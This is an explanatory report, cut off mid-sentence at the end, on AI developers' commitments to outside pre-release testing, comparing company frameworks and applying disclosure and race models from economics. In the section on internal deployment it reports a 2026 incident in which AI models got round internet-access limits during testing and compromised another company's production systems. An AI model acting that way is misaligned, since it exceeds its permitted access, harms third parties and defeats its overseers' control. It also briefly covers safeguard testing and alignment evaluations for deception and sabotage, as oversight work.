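# Commitments by AI Developers to Independent Testing Before Release

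## What is a commitment to outside testing before release?

A commitment to outside testing before release is a promise by an AI developer (a company that trains and releases AI models) that people from outside the company will test a model before customers or the public can use it. Several developers already invite outside testers. Without a commitment, however, the developer decides each time whether to invite anyone, whom to invite and how long they get, and it can skip outside testing when it expects unwelcome results. A pre-commitment is a promise made before the results are known, on terms that make it difficult or impossible to back out later.

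These commitments concern frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. The cutoff is a matter of convention. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the best. Developers know far more about these models than anyone else does, and they keep much of it confidential, often for good reasons. Buyers, regulators and the public therefore have to take the developer's word on safety unless somebody independent has checked. Outside testing is supposed to give them warranted trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable the developer is, even if that is less trust than they had before.

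### What outsiders test, and who they are

An evaluation is a structured test of a model. Some evaluations look for dangerous capabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares twelve companies' policies, lists help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research as the most common concerns. A cyber evaluation might give the model a practice network and see whether it can break in. Other evaluations test safeguards: testers attack the refusals, filters and monitoring around the model, as a malicious user would, and record how hard it is to get through. Alignment evaluations look for undesired behaviour that nobody asked for, such as deception or sabotage. Results from one type of evaluation can't replace results from another. For example, a model that could help build a weapon may be acceptable behind strong safeguards, but measuring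 its capability doesn't show whether the safeguards are strong.

Outside assessment can mean reviewing a developer's tests rather than running new ones. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from an industry body of leading developers, describes three uses for outsiders: checking the developer's own work, testing the model by independent methods, and supplying expertise or staff that the developer lacks. When OpenAI launched gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, its staff retrained the model adversarially to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make it. OpenAI then asked outside assessors to review its methods and results, because repeating the work would have been expensive. That may well have been the best use of the assessors' time, but it was not an independent test. A developer that promises "third-party assessment" could keep that promise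 with either a review or an independent test.

Third-party evaluators include nonprofits such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), companies such as Goodfire, and government bodies, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Frontier Model Forum warned in 2025 that few organisations could do this testing rigorously and securely. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), most evaluators have worked through an API, which lets outside software send requests to a model and receive its answers. In an embedded assessment, they instead work inside the company, with access to systems, staff and documents comparable to an employee's. An audit is broader than a test of one model because the auditor checks whether a company's claims and practices meet a stated standard.

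"Before release" also needs care, because a developer may already be using a model for its own research and operations, known as internal deployment, before customers get it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out different safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. Serious harm can occur before external deployment. Charnock and colleagues cite a 2026 incident in which OpenAI models got round limits on internet access during internal testing and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. A developer could have an incident like this and still keep a commitment to outside testing before release.

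### Three separate promises

A developer can make any one of three promises without the others: that outsiders will test its models, that the public will learn the result, and that a bad result will delay or change the release. People tend to hear all three when a company announces outside testing.

A commitment to outside testing before release obliges the developer only to give an evaluator access to the model. An evaluator who finds something alarming may have no right to tell anyone.

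A promise to publish results addresses selective disclosure, in which a company publishes favourable results and withholds the others. Such promises vary in strength. Charnock and colleagues describe a range from silence, to a bare statement that a review took place, to a summary, to a detailed report. Someone who reads only the summary often cannot tell whether the developer softened or withheld negative findings, a worry that Brundage and colleagues raise about public information on AI safety in general.

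The promise to delay or change a release could be the most expensive, and developers seldom tie it to what outsiders find. METR found that nine of twelve companies had conditions for halting deployment. However, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each decide for themselves whether a model is too dangerous to release. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) presents outside evaluations as additional evidence for claims about capabilities and safeguards. On that view, the evaluator informs the decision but cannot veto it.

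### The parts of a complete commitment

Charnock and colleagues pose seven design questions for embedded assessments, on scope, information gathering, duration, timing, terms, disclosure and escalation. This report adapts them into seven parts of a commitment to testing before release and adds an eighth, which is what happens if the developer breaks the commitment.

The trigger is the event that creates the duty to test, such as any release, or only the release of a model that crosses some capability threshold. The commitment must also specify which version of the model it covers. Evaluators often receive a checkpoint, a saved version of a model still in development, which may differ from the version customers get. Someone has to decide whether the test counts for the final version and whether a later upgrade requires a new test. The commitment can name the evaluator or set a rule for choosing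 one. Evaluators may get access to an ordinary API, to versions of the model that don't refuse requests, or to internal records and staff. The time allowed limits what they can do with that access, since a team with three days can run the tests it has already prepared but little else.

Publication covers who writes the account of the testing, who may remove material from it and when it appears. The consequence of a bad result is what the developer must do in response. The penalty for breach is what the developer loses if it fails to keep any part of the commitment.

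Suppose a developer commits to outside testing before it publicly releases any model that beats its last one on an agreed set of tests. Two evaluators, chosen from a list the developer doesn't control, receive the release version for six weeks, both with and without safeguards. They publish their own report, from which the developer may remove only trade secrets and dangerous details. If either evaluator finds that the model gives serious help with a biological weapon, the developer must delay release until a retest shows that the safeguards hold. If it releases the model anyway, it forfeits a large deposit.

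### From public statement to statute

A commitment is binding when a developer that breaches it faces a consequence it cannot avoid, such as a legal penalty, a contract claim or the loss of a licence. Embarrassment can hurt a company but does not make a commitment binding, because the company may decide to accept it.

A public statement is the weakest form of commitment, because a company can withdraw it by making another statement. Charnock and colleagues recount that in 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised employee-like access.

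A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. It is a stronger commitment than a speech, because it assigns duties to particular officers and gives employees a text to compare with what the company does. But the company that wrote it can rewrite it. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions since September 2023, five of them from 2026. Anthropic (2026) reports that it finished one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months on the grounds that rushing led to poor tests. That may be right, but it also shows that missing a deadline has little consequence when the same company sets the next one. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by the person who led the February 2026 rewrite, concedes that Anthropic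 had given the impression of "binding ourselves to the mast".

A contract gives the evaluator rights that a court can enforce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, introduces work with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce under protocols for scope, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. However, only the parties to a contract can invoke it, and they can agree to change it. Brundage and colleagues add that the public can rarely see the terms. A promise in a secret contract may be binding but unverifiable, meaning that no one outside the developer can check it without relying on the developer's word.

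In a joint accord, several developers make the same promise together, sometimes with a government. Examples include the Seoul commitments of 2024 and the White House accord of September 2026. How strongly an accord binds developers depends on its text. A purely voluntary accord is witnessed by more parties than a framework, but courts can't enforce it, so it binds less than a contract. An accord with penalties would bind more, because it would hold rivals to the same terms.

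Statute is the strongest form of commitment, since a developer cannot repeal it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) observe that new legislation increasingly treats companies' frameworks as instruments of accountability. California's SB 53, for example, requires a large developer to publish a framework and comply with it. A regulator can then enforce wording that the company chose, but a duty to test "as appropriate" remains just as weak. The enforceable framework may also not be the company's best-known one. OpenAI's framework for the California act is its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is separate from its older Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) describes the older document as including practices that go beyond the law.

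### The wording of three frameworks

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy requires its Risk Reports to document evaluations "conducted internally and by external parties as appropriate". These reports describe the dangers of the company's current models, and Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, not with each release. The clause therefore requires Anthropic to write up its evaluations, including any outside ones it thought appropriate, but it does not require the company to arrange an outside test of any particular model.

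In the same policy, Anthropic makes a much fuller commitment to outside review of its Risk Reports. If a report covers a model that crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research, and the public version omits too much for readers to judge its conclusions, Anthropic must give at least one outside reviewer the almost unredacted text. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic, is asked to comment within 30 days, and may publish criticism of the company that reveals nothing confidential. This commitment has most of the eight parts, but the reviewer examines a report rather than the model, possibly after the model is already in use.

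Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) commits the company to bring in outsiders for independent evaluations "when available and feasible". A more important condition in the same sentence limits this commitment to deployments that OpenAI deems to warrant deeper testing. The clause on outside tests of safeguards has the same limit. An internal Safety Advisory Group advises on such questions, but company leadership appoints its members and can decide without it. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising the framework. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the framework to the company's newest model.

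Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which governs Google DeepMind's models, is the clearest of the three about timing. Google itself assesses critical capabilities before the first external deployment of a new frontier model, except in low-risk cases such as deployment to a small group of trusted testers. It involves outsiders "where required or appropriate", and external evaluations are one of several sources it reviews "as appropriate".

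| Part | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger for outside testing | Company's judgement | Company's judgement, then availability and feasibility | Legal requirement or company's judgement |
| Model covered | Public models and some internal ones | Frontier models for external release; some internal agents | New frontier models; some risks from internal use |
| Evaluator | Open for tests; independence rules for report reviewers | Open | Open |
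| Access | Open for tests; nearly full text for reviewers | Open | Open |
| Time allowed | Open for tests; 30 days for reviewers | Open | Open |
| Publication | Reviewers may publish | Company publishes its own findings, with possible redactions | Company aims to inform governments of serious unmitigated risk |
| Consequence of a bad result | Chief executive and a senior safety officer decide | Adequate safeguards before release above a set threshold; leadership decides | Internal body must accept the remaining risk |
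| Cost of breach | Internal inquiry; yearly outside check of procedure | Internal inquiry and correction | Internal review of adherence |

Loose wording has some justification, because qualified evaluators are scarce, a minor update may not need them, and a company that promises a full outside test of everything will probably break its word. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, defends the 2026 rewrite on the similar ground that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company will not follow in practice. However, scarcity would equally justify a narrow, firm promise, such as an outside test of each developer's most capable model once a year. An outsider would struggle to show that a company had broken a promise to test "as appropriate".

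How a developer responds to a bad test result depends partly on its competitors. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make a strong case for safety and it does not yet match them. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without them, as long as OpenAI says so publicly, stays more protective than that developer, and judges that overall risk does not meaningfully rise. When Google weighs the risk of misuse, it considers whether similar models with weaker protections are already public.

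## Why would a developer bind itself in advance?

The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google mostly leave the company free to decide about outside testing when the time comes. This lets the company decide with more information. A developer may still do better by giving up some of that freedom, because regulators and customers know it can decide later and give less weight to its favourable reports as a result. How much it gains depends on how much people already trust it.

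### Promises that a developer will later want to break

Having fewer options can be an advantage, as the economist Thomas Schelling explained in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), later a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict*. He imagined a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000, facing a seller who knows this. If the buyer just says he won't pay more than $16,000, the seller has no reason to believe him. But he could first make an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him, so he won't pay it. Once the seller knows about the bet, she can accept $16,000 or keep the house.

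A developer that commits to testing is making a promise, whereas a buyer who binds himself in a negotiation is trying to pressure the seller. Textbooks list the right to be sued among a corporation's privileges. Schelling explained that a company nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money, because lenders would have only its goodwill to rely on. Similarly, a developer wants regulators and customers to believe a favourable test report, and they have more reason to believe it if the developer would have had to show them an unfavourable one.

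The developer's incentives change once the test result arrives. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, which means that the best plan at the outset stops being the best choice later, even though nothing unexpected has happened. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, illustrated it with a government that doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain. If the government announced that it would never build dams there, and people believed it, they would stay away. But everyone can see that once the houses exist, the government will prefer to protect them, so people build the houses and the government builds the dams. Patents raise the same problem. Before an invention exists, society wants to promise the inventor a monopoly, and afterwards it would rather let everyone copy the invention.

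In Kydland and Prescott's two-period model, people act in the first period on what they expect the government to do in the second. The best plan takes into account how these expectations affect behaviour. By the second period, people have already acted, so a government choosing afresh treats their behaviour as fixed and ignores that effect. Even a government that cares about the whole future may choose this way, because nothing binds its later choice.

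Suppose that in January a developer wants outsiders to test its model, because a good report will help it. In June a bad report arrives, and publishing it can only hurt. If the developer is free to withhold the report, it probably will. The regulator could predict this in January, so it gives little credit to the good reports that do appear. In Kydland and Prescott's main example, on inflation, a government that keeps its discretion gets higher inflation and no less unemployment, because people already expect the inflation. The right to withhold a report may be worth just as little to a developer once everyone expects it to use that right.

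### What an audience can infer from silence

According to a well-known argument in economics, independent testing before release should not require a promise. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in each box and can't lie about it, but he may say nothing or be vague. If he says that a box holds at least six apples, buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, because if it held seven, he would have said seven. If he says nothing, they should conclude that the box is empty.

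Suppose four developers have verified safety scores of 90, 70, 40 and 10. If all of them stay silent, the public assumes each has the average score, 52.5. The two developers with the highest scores can do better by publishing them, so they do. The average among the silent developers is now 25, which gives the developer with 40 a reason to publish too. Only the developer with 10 remains silent, and everyone can work out that its score is the lowest.

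Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a general result about a salesman who may leave out facts about his product but can't misstate them. A buyer who can tell when the salesman is withholding something assumes the worst, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything relevant. If AI testing worked like this, the same suspicion would be enough to prevent selective disclosure.

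The argument holds only if disclosure is free and someone can check what is disclosed. Grossman gives the example of a doctor whose research on ulcers would take years of medical training to explain to a patient, so the patient can't reasonably treat the doctor's silence as an admission. A report on a model's knowledge of biological weapons has the same problem, and publishing it in full might also help an attacker. So even a developer with an excellent result could have good reasons not to disclose it.

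The audience must also know that the evidence exists. Milgrom acknowledges that his buyer can, in effect, verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Outsiders can't normally verify that statement when an AI developer makes it, because the developer can have a model tested without announcing it.

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information whose release would not harm the business itself. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, explain how his answer changes the earlier argument. If the audience thinks a seller may have no information, sellers with bad news can hide among those with none. Their example is a PhD student looking for an academic job. She will mention a paper that a journal has invited her to revise, but if the journal rejected it she can say nothing, and employers won't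 know whether she ever submitted it. *How to Sell Hard Information* (2020) describes a market for certificates in which a seller who hides a poor score also looks identical to one who never took the test.

### One published test or five private ones

An example shows how much a commitment can be worth. Suppose a regulator thinks a new model is safe with probability 0.7 and will accept it only if that probability reaches 0.8, so without a test it refuses the model. The developer doesn't know whether the model is safe either. An evaluator offers a test that passes 95% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones.

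Suppose the developer commits to one test by a named evaluator, who will publish the result whatever it is. The chance of a pass is

0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.665 + 0.060 = 0.725.

The probability of a pass is 0.725, of which safe models account for 0.665. After a pass, the regulator's belief that the model is safe rises to 0.665 / 0.725 = 0.917, and the regulator accepts the model. After a failure, the belief falls to 0.127, and the regulator refuses it. The commitment therefore raises the developer's chance of acceptance from 0 to 0.725.

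The test does not raise the regulator's belief on average, since 0.917 and 0.127, weighted by their probabilities, average to the original 0.7. The developer gains only because the regulator decides by a threshold, and the model would fall short of it without the test. If the reward rose in a straight line with belief, as the price of an asset might, the developer would gain nothing on average. DeMarzo and colleagues make this point about a seller whose choice of test everyone can observe. Such a seller would rather skip a test that costs money.

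Now suppose instead that the developer can privately ask five evaluators, whose errors are independent, and show the regulator any pass it gets. A safe model is almost certain to pass at least once. An unsafe model fails all five tests with probability 0.8⁵ = 0.328, so it passes at least once with probability 0.672. When the regulator sees a pass, its belief is therefore

0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.672) = 0.776,

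and it refuses the model. This is hard on a developer that asked only one evaluator and passed. Its report is exactly the one that would have won acceptance under a commitment, but the regulator can't tell how many other evaluators it asked.

| Evaluators the developer can ask | Chance that an unsafe model passes at least once | Regulator's belief after seeing a pass | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
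| 1 | 0.200 | 0.917 | 0.725 |
| 2 | 0.360 | 0.866 | 0.806 |
| 3 | 0.488 | 0.827 | 0.846 |
| 4 | 0.590 | 0.798 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.672 | 0.776 | 0 |

In this example, the commitment is valuable because it limits the number of attempts. If the regulator knew that the developer had run only one private test, a pass would be as convincing as a published one, and the regulator would refuse the model if the developer reported no result, just as it would after a failure.

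Self-interest can lead a developer to commit to a test while preferring a weak one. In the middle of the table, a developer does best when the regulator knows that the developer can ask three evaluators. The developer's chance of acceptance is then 0.846, but the chance that the regulator accepts an unsafe model rises from 0.06 to 0.146. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2009) studies when one party can persuade another to change her action, and the same reasoning applies to a developer that can design the test itself. The developer's ideal test here would pass every safe model and 58% of unsafe ones. After a pass, the regulator would put the probability that the model is safe at exactly 0.8, and the developer would win acceptance with probability 0.875.

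The five-evaluator result assumes that the regulator sees only one report. Milgrom analysed this kind of limit, in which a buyer can take in only some of the seller's data, and found an equilibrium in which the seller always shows the most favourable items. A regulator that could examine all five reports might demand four passes. It would then accept the model with probability 0.686 and almost never accept an unsafe one. But it would have to know that the model had been tested no more than five times, since an unsafe model tested twenty times would pass four times on average.

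The example also assumes that evaluators' errors are independent. Evaluators who use similar methods tend to make the same mistakes, so asking more of them would help an unsafe model less than the table suggests.

### Developers that people already trust

If the regulator already believes the model is safe with probability 0.85, it will accept the model untested. Committing to a test would lower the chance of acceptance from 1 to 0.8375, because a failed test would reduce the regulator's belief to 0.26, too low for acceptance. With these error rates, a developer gains by committing only if the regulator's initial belief is between about 0.46 and 0.8. Below 0.46, even a passed test would not persuade the regulator to accept the model.

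A developer in this favourable position may still want to run the test privately, for its own information or for advertising. If the model fails, the developer can use Dye's result. Suppose the regulator thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the developer ran a test and would have hidden a failure. Silence then lowers the regulator's belief only from 0.85 to 0.84, and it accepts a model that has failed. The regulator will continue to accept the model despite the developer's silence until it puts the chance of a hidden test above about 36%.

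So the developers that can most easily hide a bad result also gain the least by giving up that option. A developer that needs nobody's approval to release a model is in much the same position, unless customers, insurers or investors set their own threshold. Pressure from competitors could change this, but on these numbers the most trusted companies are unlikely to volunteer.

Choosing the test gives a developer another advantage. DeMarzo and colleagues model a seller who picks a test in private, sees the result, and then either discloses it or claims to have none. Buyers learn which test the seller took only if the seller discloses the result, so when the seller discloses nothing, the price they pay doesn't depend on the test. The seller can therefore gain by secretly switching to a test whose failures are very bad news, hiding a failure and disclosing anything better. In equilibrium, sellers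 choose the test that most lowers the price buyers will pay when no result is disclosed.

This favours simple pass/fail tests that almost every reasonable product can pass. DeMarzo and colleagues find that a regulator could make prices more informative by imposing a minimum standard. An AI developer that promises "an outside test" therefore needs to specify how demanding the test will be or leave that decision to someone else, who will have their own incentives.

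### Commitments as costly signals

A signal is costly when the losses from sending it falsely would deter most of those who might try. *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), treats costly signals as a tool of AI policy. The brief mainly covers governments that might misread one another, but it also notes that private companies lead much of AI innovation and that their motives may differ from those of their home states.

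A commitment to testing can be a costly signal if the developer knows more about its model than the regulator does. In the worked example, suppose the developer knows whether its model is safe. A safe model has a 5% chance of failing the published test, and an unsafe one has an 80% chance. If failure led only to refusal, a developer with an unsafe model would still commit, because the regulator would otherwise refuse the model, and the model might pass the test by luck.

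Suppose, though, that a public failure also costs the developer something, such as a deposit or lost customers, and that the regulator refuses every model that fails. The developer with the unsafe model has a 20% chance of winning acceptance and an 80% chance of paying the cost, so it will not commit if the cost is more than a quarter of the value of acceptance. A developer with a safe model would still commit unless the cost were more than nineteen times that value. Between those limits, a developer's willingness to commit is evidence of safety before anyone runs the test. Real developers seldom know this much about their models, so their willingness to commit would distinguish safe models from unsafe ones less reliably.

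CSET warns that costly signals involve tensions between transparency, privacy and security, depend on context for their effectiveness, and can be noisy enough to confuse some audiences. These warnings all apply to testing. The test report that would best convince a sceptic might also be the most useful to an attacker. One safe model in twenty would fail the test in the example, and some members of the public might take unusually thorough testing as a sign that the model is unusually dangerous.

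### Should observers judge conduct instead?

Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, doubts that commitments are the right thing to ask for. Every company would like the benefits of making a commitment without having to keep it, so outsiders who rely on commitments have to keep designing rewards and penalties that make this difficult. They may also lack the power to extract a commitment, and even if they get one, they may struggle to judge its credibility because AI work is so complex. Rosenstock suggests judging a company's trustworthiness from its wider behaviour, including what it does in the ordinary course of business without having promised anything.

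Some behaviour is much harder to fake than a promise. In Rosenstock's comparison from biology, a Thomson's gazelle that sees a predator may leap high into the air, showing that it is agile and would be hard to catch. Poisonous frogs advertise themselves with bright colours, but harmless frogs can have them too. A company's statement of ethical principles is more like the frog's colouring, because a careless company can publish the same words as a careful one. Delaying a profitable launch after an outside evaluator found a problem would be more like the gazelle's leap, because it is harder to fake.

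This is a good reason not to give credit for promises alone, but conduct is hard to interpret when nobody has said in advance what should happen. Suppose a developer releases a model and no outside report appears. The developer may never have arranged a test, the evaluator may have been busy, or the model may have failed. If the developer had promised a report from a named evaluator by the release date, observers could treat the missing report as a breach without guessing at the reason. The promise also supplies a premise that the Grossman and Milgrom argument needs, which is that the audience knows there should be something to disclose.

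Schelling worked on the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for Europe after the Second World War, and recalls in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he saw his ideas at work in the negotiations. In 1950 the agency in charge declared that it would give larger allotments to countries with especially sound policies and smaller ones to countries without them. However, it had not set the base figures and would eventually have to set them by judgement. As Schelling notes in the 1956 essay, the plan was not believable because, without a fixed point of comparison, nobody would be able to tell afterwards whether the agency had added or subtracted anything.

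He advised attaching threats to visible acts and leaving as little room as possible for discretion, even if the resulting terms are somewhat arbitrary. He made a similar point about promises whose fulfilment is hard to observe. Six weeks of access for an evaluator is an arbitrary figure, but anyone who knows the start date can check it, which isn't true of "adequate access". He also recommended breaking a large promise into smaller ones, so that each side can find out early, with little at stake, whether the other keeps its word. A developer could announce the evaluator, then the date access began, then the version under test, all before anyone knew the result.

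Rosenstock's position is compatible with this, since she counts agreeing to independent audits as a possible signal of good conduct. Her warning about targets is harder to answer. Once companies are rewarded for scoring well on a measure, they work to raise their scores, and the measure becomes a worse guide to what it was supposed to track. If a commitment names a particular test, the developer can train its model to pass it. A better commitment would specify the evaluator, the dates and the duty to publish, but let the evaluator choose the tests and keep them secret from the developer. The public would then depend more on the evaluator's judgement.

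## When does keeping the promise pay?

The worked example in the previous section assumed that a developer that commits to a published test will carry it out. But testing costs money, and waiting for an evaluator delays the release. Once the promise has won people's trust, the developer may be better off skipping the test and hoping that nobody notices. Whether it is better off depends on five quantities, three of which outsiders and competitors largely control.

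### The conditions for an honest promise

Let *t* be the value to the developer of the extra trust that the promise brings, *c* the cost of testing, *g* the gain from releasing sooner, *s* the penalty for breaking the promise, and *q* the probability that someone detects the breach. A developer that gets caught pays the penalty and also loses the trust. It has three options:

- Never promise. The developer releases early and gets *g*.
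- Promise and keep the promise. It gets *t* − *c*.
- Promise and break the promise. It gets *g*, keeps *t* if nobody notices, and pays *s* if somebody does, which comes to *g* + (1 − *q*)*t* − *qs* on average.

Keeping the promise is at least as good as breaking it when *t* − *c* ≥ *g* + (1 − *q*)*t* − *qs*, which simplifies to

*q*(*t* + *s*) ≥ *g* + *c*.

The left side is what the developer expects to lose by cheating, and the right side is what cheating saves. Making and keeping the promise is at least as good as never promising when

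*t* − *c* ≥ *g*.

The condition for making a promise does not include the penalty for breaking it or the chance of detection. A heavier penalty can stop a developer from breaking a promise, but it can only indirectly encourage the developer to make one, if people trust the promise more because of the penalty.

Suppose that *t* = 30, *c* = 10, *g* = 15 and *s* = 20, in any unit of money. The developer gets 20 from keeping the promise and 15 from never promising, so it is willing to promise. It will keep the promise if 50*q* ≥ 25, that is, if outsiders detect at least half of all breaches. The table changes one value at a time.

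| Case | Promise and keep | Never promise | Detection needed to deter a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 20 | 15 | 0.50 |
| No penalty (*s* = 0) | 20 | 15 | 0.83 |
| Rivals commit too (*g* = 5) | 20 | 5 | 0.30 |
| Sharper race (*g* = 25) | 20 | 25 | No honest promise |

Without a penalty, only the loss of trust deters the developer from breaking its promise, so outsiders must catch five breaches in six to make keeping it worthwhile. If rivals also wait for tests, the developer loses less by waiting, and catching 30% of breaches is enough. In the more intense race, no detection rate makes promising and keeping the promise the best choice, because the developer does better by never promising.

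A developer might still make a promise it plans to break. It would release early whether or not it promised, so *g* doesn't affect the choice between a false promise and silence. The false promise is better for the developer whenever *q* is below *t*/(*t* + *s*), which is 0.6 here. In the sharper race, a developer that expects outsiders to catch fewer than 60% of breaches will therefore promise and cheat. With no penalty, a false promise is better than silence at any detection rate below 1. An audience that understood this would stop believing promises, and *t* would shrink for honest developers as well.

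Penalties can make up for poor detection, but only if they are very large. With the starting values and a detection rate of 0.25, the penalty would have to be 70 instead of 20. At a detection rate of 0.1, it would have to be 220, more than seven times the value of the trust.

These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody has measured the five quantities for a real developer. The quantities will also vary between companies. A developer that people already trust has a low *t*, for the reasons given in the previous section, and one that would have paid for outside testing anyway has a *c* near zero. The gain from an early release comes at once, while the gain from trust builds over years, so a company short of cash may give trust little weight.

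### Promising alone, conditionally or together

A developer that commits unilaterally, as Anthropic did in 2026, bears the whole loss from waiting while its rivals release. In the sharper race that loss is 25, more than the 20 it gains from an honest promise.

The developer could instead make a conditional promise to submit to testing as long as its main rival does the same. If the rival agrees, *g* falls to 5 and keeping the promise pays. If the rival refuses, the developer releases early and gets 25, as it would have done without promising. The developer therefore loses little by offering a conditional promise, but the arrangement can easily break down. With several rivals, a single refusal can release everyone from their promises, and each developer must be able to check whether the others are complying. A developer looking for a way out could also claim that a rival cheated first.

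In a joint commitment, all the developers bind themselves at once, so none has to go first. But the benefit of being trusted, *t*, may shrink, because part of it comes from customers who prefer a tested model to an untested one, and this advantage disappears if every model has passed a test. The part that comes from regulators and the public, who might otherwise restrict the whole industry, should remain. With *g* at 5 and *c* at 10, the joint promise is still worthwhile as long as *t* stays above 15.

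*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses a race between two firms that can each choose any speed from a complete pause to a sprint. A safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, advances at a fixed, slower rate. In the pattern the paper describes, the leading firm races to a chosen distance above the threshold, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. The trailing firm always races. If the firms are level, both pause up to a certain distance above the threshold and race beyond that distance. This suggests that rivals should agree on restraint before both are far above the threshold.

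Whether *g* falls when rivals commit depends on how the race works. The temptation to cheat might instead grow, because a developer that breaks its promise while all the others wait for their test results could have the market to itself.

### Voluntary commitments in a simulated race

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) modelled such a race with evolutionary game theory. In this method, players copy whoever is doing better instead of calculating their best move, and the researchers work out which behaviour becomes common in the long run.

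Two developers compete over about 100 rounds for a prize of 10,000. In each round they also share a market worth 4. A careful developer pays 1 per round for safety precautions and moves at speed 1, while a careless one pays nothing and moves at speed 1.5. The first to finish takes the prize, and they split it if they tie. A careless developer may suffer a disaster, in which case it loses everything. The following payoffs per round, rounded to whole numbers, come from the paper's formulas with two probabilities of disaster.

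| Developer's choice | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 51 | 1 |
| Careless, disaster probability 0.6 | 61 | 31 |
| Careless, disaster probability 0.75 | 38 | 19 |

In this model, when the probability is 0.6, a developer gains from carelessness whether its rival is careful (about 10) or careless (about 30). When the probability is 0.75, a developer that is sure its rival will be careful prefers to be careful too, because it gets 51 instead of 38. It cuts corners only if it expects its rival to do so. Assurance that the rival will be careful would therefore be enough at 0.75, but at 0.6 the developers also need a penalty.

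Han and colleagues divide the race into three zones by the probability of disaster. With these speeds, if the probability is below about 0.33, two careless developers earn more than two careful ones, and carelessness spreads. Above about 0.78, two careful developers earn more, and carefulness spreads. In the dilemma zone between these values, developers would earn more if all were careful, but carelessness spreads anyway.

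The researchers then let developers agree to be careful before the race starts. The agreement takes effect only if both sign. This gives five strategies:

- Sign, be careful if the other developer signs too, and leave cheats unpunished.
- Sign, be careful if the other developer signs too, and punish cheats.
- Sign and cheat.
- Refuse to sign and be careless.
- Refuse to sign and be careful anyway.

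Developers that sign honestly, whether or not they punish cheats, make a conditional promise, because they are careless if the other side refuses to sign. Punishment slows down both the cheat and the developer that imposes it. In another version, an outside institution does the punishing. Nobody punishes a developer for being careless if it openly refused to sign.

In a population of 100 developers, one earning *f*₁ copies another earning *f*₂ with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(*f*₂ − *f*₁))), where β measures how strongly differences in earnings affect copying. Developers also occasionally try a strategy at random. In the low-risk zone, most developers end up refusing to sign and racing. In the lower part of the dilemma zone, developers who sign and punish cheats become the most common. At higher risks, most developers are careful without signing. The pattern held when β was ten times smaller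 or larger.

The paper compared this with punishing all careless developers, whether or not they had promised anything. Effective punishment that used few resources suppressed carelessness even in the low-risk zone, which the paper calls over-regulation. Weak punishment left much of the dilemma zone unsafe. Voluntary agreements did better in both respects, because a developer that refused to sign escaped punishment but also lost the chance to work with a careful partner. But when punishment was inefficient, some developers signed and then broke the agreement.

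Two of the model's assumptions matter a great deal for AI testing. The model assumes that cheating is always visible, so *q* is effectively 1, and that a disaster costs the careless developer its own earnings but does not harm the public. Its conclusion that haste is desirable at low risk would change if a disaster also hurt people outside the race. This makes it harder to defend leaving developers alone on the grounds that they openly refused to commit.

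Han and colleagues also point out that a vaccine maker can't collect the prize until it has shown the authorities that its product is safe, while the winner of an AI race can usually deploy without doing so. Where approval is compulsory, a company gains nothing by skipping the tests, and *g* falls to zero or below.

### Who has a reason to enforce?

The race model assumes that an institution will punish cheats. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) instead gives regulators interests of their own. Its model has three populations: users, who choose whether to adopt an AI system; developers, who choose whether to comply with safety rules; and regulators, who choose whether to enforce the rules or save the expense. The regulators could be private audit firms to which a government has delegated enforcement.

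Compliance costs a developer 0.5, and a regulator that enforces the rules can impose a penalty of 1.5 on a developer that ignores them. Since developers only sell to users who adopt, compliance pays when

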